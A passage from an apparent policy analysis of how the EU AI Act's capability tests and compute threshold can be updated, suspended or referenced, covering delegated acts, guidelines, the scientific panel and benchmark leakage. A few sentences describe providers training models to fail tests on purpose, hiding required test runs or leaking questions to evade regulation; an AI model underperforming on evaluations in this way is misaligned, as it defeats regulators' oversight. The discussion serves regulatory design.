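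The AI Act's labelling rule applies to systems already on the market, but it does not make their earlier, unmarked output unlawful. The rule requires providers of systems that generate images, text or other content to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Article 111(4) gives providers with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to add this marking. The European Commission had proposed six months instead of four, and described the period as a transition for providers that need to add the technology "retroactively".

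Some duties cover only future conduct but are still impossible to fulfil for a model already in circulation. If a provider has published its model's weights, thousands of people may have copies, and a new duty to guard the weights against theft comes too late. The regulator can still require the provider to assess the risks, warn users and report incidents it learns about. It should not fine the provider for failing to undo a release that was lawful.

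A provider that trained its model to answer version 1 questions wrongly, or hid test runs that it had a duty to report, broke the rules in force at the time. The regulator can cancel the old decision from the date it was made and punish the cheating without applying version 2 to the past. An honest provider that benefited from a flaw in the regulator's test should lose its exemption only for the future.

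## Who may change the test, and how quickly?

A regulator that finds its secret test questions on the internet can replace them only if it has the legal power to. That depends on whether legislators name the test in the statute or leave it to the regulator, a standards body or a group of scientists. The more they delegate, the faster someone can usually change the test, but the less control elected politicians have over which companies have legal duties.

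### Five places for a test

The table compares the main options in the EU. A delegated act is a binding rule that the European Commission makes under a power granted by a statute. It can add to or amend the statute, but only in non-essential parts.

| Place | Who decides | Who can object | Time needed | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | European Parliament and Council (the member states' governments) | Either can refuse to agree | About eight months for the 2026 amendments | Companies can rarely attack it directly, but can contest it in a case about its application |
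| Delegated act | Commission | Parliament or Council can veto it | Drafting, then usually three to six months | EU courts can annul it, for example if the Commission exceeded its power |
| Guidelines | Commission | Companies can comment, but nobody has a veto | About three months from draft to final text in 2025 | Usually only in a case about a decision that relies on them |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies, at the Commission's request | National standards bodies vote on it, and governments can object later | Often years | EU courts can interpret it if it supports an EU law |
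| Expert list | Scientists | Depends on the law that creates the list | Possibly weeks | Through the regulator's decision, if the experts only advise |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, shows how long it can take to amend a statute. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, and it entered into force on 27 July. The legislators were in a hurry because the rules for high-risk systems would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August, so an amendment without such a deadline could easily take longer. If the Act had named a test whose questions leaked on the day of the proposal, the regulator would have had to keep using the leaked questions for more than eight months.

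The Commission can write guidelines much faster. It circulated draft guidelines for general-purpose models in April 2025 and released the final text on 18 July. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission changed its position on a number of points in between. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act GPAI guidelines* (2025) says the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so it could use them to tell providers which tests it will look at. But they aren't binding, and a provider could still argue in court that the Act means something else.

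Technical standards for the AI Act have been slow to arrive. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that this was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, by 16 months for recruitment software. A standard could sensibly describe how to run and document a capability test, since good practice changes fairly slowly. But a standards committee is poorly suited to holding the test questions, because its members often work for the companies whose systems will be tested.

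The AI Act's scientific panel would be the obvious body to keep a list of tests. It has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, and its tasks include helping to develop benchmarks and advising on which models present systemic risk (*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The panel only advises, however, and even after a formal alert the Commission "may" use its powers but doesn't have to (ai-act-law.eu). EU courts also limit how much discretion legislators can give to outside bodies. A new law could respect that limit by letting the panel propose changes to the list and giving the Commission, say, 30 days to adopt each one or publish its reasons for refusing.

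### The duty in Article 51(3)

Article 51(3) of the AI Act says that the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the article's thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. This duty has no deadline, and the Commission is the first judge of what is necessary. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the July 2026 amendments require the Commission to adopt other delegated acts, on overlapping rules for certain AI-enabled products, by 2 August 2027. A court can easily see whether the Commission has missed that deadline, but it would be much harder to prove that a new compute threshold had become necessary.

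The power clearly covers the figure of 10^25 operations, and it would probably also let the Commission name a basket of benchmarks like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed. But the definition of high-impact capabilities is in Article 3(64), which Article 51(3) doesn't mention. The Commission can therefore probably choose how to compare a model with the most advanced ones, but only the legislators could replace that comparison with a fixed standard, such as the ability to break into a particular network.

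Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council, which then have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months. Parliament can block the act by a majority of all its members and the Council by a qualified majority, but neither can amend it. The act can take effect before the period ends only if both say they won't object.

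A new threshold notified on 1 December 2026 would normally take effect around 1 March 2027, or 1 June with an extension. Some tests last hardly longer than that, as METR's task set showed in 2026. The wait is reasonable for changing the legal threshold, which decides who has duties, but too long for replacing leaked questions. A delegated act could avoid this delay by setting the threshold, the types of task and the method of linking versions, and leaving each set of questions to the AI Office. The Office could then swap one random set of questions for another from the same pool as an administrative step, but adding a new type of task would need another delegated act.

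A provider directly affected by a delegated act could ask the EU's General Court to annul it. The judges would check whether the Commission had stayed within its powers and given adequate reasons. On technical questions they usually look only for a manifest error, so a provider would be unlikely to win by showing only that another benchmark was slightly better.

### The dispute over the compute threshold

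EU policymakers were already considering a new compute threshold in early 2025. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* links this to the sudden success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In November 2025 the technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Digital Omnibus had missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025).

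DeepSeek's success was, if anything, an argument for a lower threshold, because it suggested that a developer could build a strong model with less computing power. CCIA wanted a higher one. Both can have a point, since the Act's standard is to match the most advanced models. Suppose the leading model took C operations to train, and the most efficient competitor could get the same capability with e times fewer. A threshold that just includes the competitor's model would be

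T = C / e.

For illustration, if C is 5 × 10^26 and e is 10, T is 5 × 10^25, five times the present figure. If training budgets then grow fourfold while e doubles, T doubles. If instead e rises to 100 and budgets stay the same, T falls to 5 × 10^24, half the present figure. Article 51(3) lists "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons for an update, but does not require the figure to rise.

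In February 2026 it was unclear how soon the Commission would act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, described an internal document listing the year's priorities for secondary legislation. The Commission had set aside the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk and a method for estimating energy use. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises the same press account, lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities and adds that the items set aside might still have been due that year. The Commission has since adopted its top priority, a set of procedural rules for enforcement, including fines.

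In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

The threshold is almost certainly still 10^25 in December 2026. The European Commission's page on Article 51 gave that number in late November, in a text consolidated to 27 July. The Digital Omnibus had left the duty to update the threshold unchanged. Neither Uuk's newsletter of 24 November nor the Commission's account of the scientific panel's meeting on 23 November reports a new one. Even if the Commission had notified an act changing the threshold in late November, Parliament and the Council would normally have until late February to object.

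The best argument for waiting is predictability. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August, and a provider planning a training run needs to know which threshold will apply when it finishes. The scientific panel, which could advise on a better threshold, has existed only since June. But delay also causes problems for the regulator. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff. If 40 models pass the threshold, the unit has less than one person per model and will spend part of its time on models far behind the frontier. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by announcing a review date now and applying any new threshold only to training runs that start after a stated day.

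### Fixed and self-updating references

A law that relies on somebody else's test also has to specify which edition applies. US federal agencies can make an outside standard binding by referring to it in a regulation without printing the whole text, a practice called incorporation by reference. Under 1 CFR part 51, the reference covers only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved. If a private body publishes a new edition, the old one remains binding until the agency amends its regulation.

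The rule protects the public's right to know the law and comment before it changes. With a self-updating reference, a private body could give a company new duties by editing a document, and the agency might not have read the changes. This matters for AI tests because developers sometimes pay for them, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. If a regulation automatically followed the latest edition of such a test, a developer might influence its own legal duties and its competitors'.

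A fixed reference can force a regulator to use a test that everyone knows is useless. A self-updating reference can avoid this but may replace one bad test with another. A regulation that named SWE-bench Verified would have kept requiring it after OpenAI rejected it in February 2026, while one that followed OpenAI's recommendations would have switched to SWE-bench Pro and then dropped it in July.

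A self-updating reference is less risky when the same authority controls both texts, as with one in the Commission's guidelines. If a company modifies another company's systemic-risk model and doesn't know how much compute went into the original, it compares the compute used in its own training with a third of the threshold in Article 51(2), according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A third is currently about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If the Commission raised the Article 51(2) threshold to 10^26, that figure would rise to about 3.3 × 10^25 without an amendment to the guidelines. Only the EU institutions could cause the change, and companies could learn of it during the objection period, before it took effect.

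A regulator could update capability tests quickly and keep public control over them by maintaining its own list of dated test versions and referring only to that list in its decisions. When an outside body issued a new version, the regulator would check it, publish the differences and add it to the list after a comment period of perhaps 30 days. A company would always know which version applied, and no outside body could change the law on its own.

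### Refreshing by date or by condition

EU legislators recently set fixed start dates for another part of the AI Act, the high-risk rules. The Commission had proposed making the start depend on a condition, but Parliament and the Council both rejected this, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI*. The Legal 500 points out that the final dates don't depend on the publication of standards, so companies shouldn't count on a further delay.

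A fixed date works well for starting a duty, because companies need time to prepare, but less well for replacing a test, because questions can leak on any day. If a regulator replaces its test every six months and leaks happen at random, a leaked test stays in use for three months on average. Replacing a sound test also adds avoidable error, because each replacement requires another conversion to a new scale. In the earlier example of ten conversions in five years, replacing the test only three times would cut the combined error from 0.44 to about 0.24.

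Limited staff time is another reason to replace tests when set conditions are met rather than on a fixed schedule. If a unit of 36 people had to replace ten tests twice a year, it would have less than two working years of staff time for each of the 20 replacements, even if it did nothing else.

Somebody has to decide when a condition for changing the test has been met, and companies will try to influence that decision. A developer that expects a bad result could post questions online to get the test withdrawn. The law can remove most of the benefit of doing this by making the developer take a reserve version straight away. A regulator may also be slow to admit that its own test is faulty. A yearly review by outside experts would help with that, so a sensible law would set both a date for the review and conditions for acting sooner.

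*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin et al., 2025) proposes criteria for retiring a benchmark fully or partially. The distinction is useful in law because a regulator can remove a few faulty tasks and keep the rest, but has to retire the whole set if all the answers have leaked.

For a test with a fixed threshold, the conditions should concern errors near that threshold. A regulator could commit to act if fresh questions showed that scores there were wrong by more than 3 points, or if faulty tasks could move a model across the threshold. With a score near 70% and two independent question sets of the same size, each set needs about 1,800 questions for a 3-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. A regulator with smaller sets would have to choose a larger margin or pool results from several models.

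### Withdrawing a defective test

Even a well-designed condition is of little use if the regulator has to wait months for permission to act. Suppose the answers to a clearance test have leaked, and the regulator clears two models a month. If replacing the test takes six months, the regulator could clear 12 models on worthless evidence. It therefore needs the power to suspend a test on the day it finds the defect.

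Some EU laws let an urgent delegated act take effect immediately, subject to a later veto. Article 97 of the AI Act has no such procedure. As a partial substitute, the Commission can designate an individual model under Article 51(1)(b) without waiting for a new threshold. That would help if a faulty trigger test had missed one dangerous model, but it would be a slow way to correct results for dozens of models.

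If a regulator can suspend a test in an emergency, the law has to specify which rules apply during the suspension. When a trigger test is suspended, every provider might otherwise claim that it had no duties. The law could keep each tested model in its present category and use the compute presumption for new ones. When a clearance test is suspended, the regulator could stop granting clearances until a reserve version was ready, and order quick retests of models that had passed since the leak.

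The power could also be abused. A government could suspend a trigger test to spare a favoured company, or a clearance test to keep a foreign one out. A suspension should therefore end automatically after a short period, such as 90 days, unless the regulator publishes evidence of the defect and starts to replace the test. The regulator should not be able to use a suspension to change the threshold. A provider should be able to ask a court for a rapid decision, since a two-year appeal would come too late to remedy a 90-day suspension.

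### Depending less on one test

#### A presumption based on compute

Legislators can reduce the damage from a bad test by making fewer decisions depend on it. If the law presumes a model's classification from its training compute, a capability test matters only when a provider contests that classification or the regulator wants to add a model below the compute threshold. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a reply to the Commission's consultation filed in the German parliament's lobby register, gives perhaps the fairest argument for such a presumption. It calls capability evaluations the best metric, but accepts that training compute could provide legal certainty in the near term. It also warns that a compute threshold may cover too many models.

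Compute is easier to predict than a test score, but it isn't free of measurement error. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes estimates based on hardware and estimates based on the model's parameters. A simple hardware estimate is

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time.

A developer might run 10,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips achieve 40% of their top speed, the total is about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU threshold. At 30%, the total is about 0.78 × 10^25, and the presumption doesn't apply. The developer can measure this percentage, but an outsider usually has to guess it. The *Collection* also discusses the problem of verifying training runs, including undeclared ones.

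A compute threshold can't leak or saturate, and a developer can't pass or fail it by training on the answers. Opponents can fairly reply that developers will find better ways around it every year, so the law will miss a growing number of capable models unless the regulator actively looks for them.

#### A broad standard with tests as evidence

The law could instead describe the dangerous capability in words and let the regulator consider every relevant test. If one test became contaminated, the regulator could give it less weight and rely on others, without an amendment to the law. This standard would also be the hardest for a developer to evade, because training a model to fail one public test would achieve little if the regulator could use a secret test, look at incidents or ask experts to try the model.

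The main objection to a broad standard is that it makes decisions hard to predict. A developer can't know in advance how the regulator will weigh six conflicting results, and two similar models could get different decisions. Each case may also take longer, because the regulator has to explain and defend its judgement. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission's guidelines confirm a provider's right to challenge a designation. If challenged, a regulator with a broad standard has to defend its whole assessment, while one with a binding test could defend its decision by showing that it had run the test correctly.

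Published examples would make a broad standard more predictable. The regulator could say that it will normally take no action against a model that scores below 40% on each of three current tests under the official protocol, unless there is specific evidence of danger. This would give developers of weaker models most of the certainty of a fixed threshold. The exception is necessary because a developer could otherwise avoid action by training its model to score 39%.

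#### Regular review of the definitions

California's SB 53 sets the compute threshold in the statute but requires advice on whether to change it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, and recommend any updates to the legislature.

Leaving changes to the legislature is the most predictable of the alternatives, since nothing changes until elected legislators pass a new law. It is also the slowest, and a developer that finds a way below the threshold may benefit for a year or more before the legislature responds. California has a date for its review but leaves the decision to the legislature, while the European Commission can change the threshold itself but has no deadline for considering a change. The EU could add one by requiring the Commission each year to adopt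 a new threshold or publish its reasons and evidence for keeping the old one. A provider or member state that disagreed would then at least have a reasoned decision to challenge.
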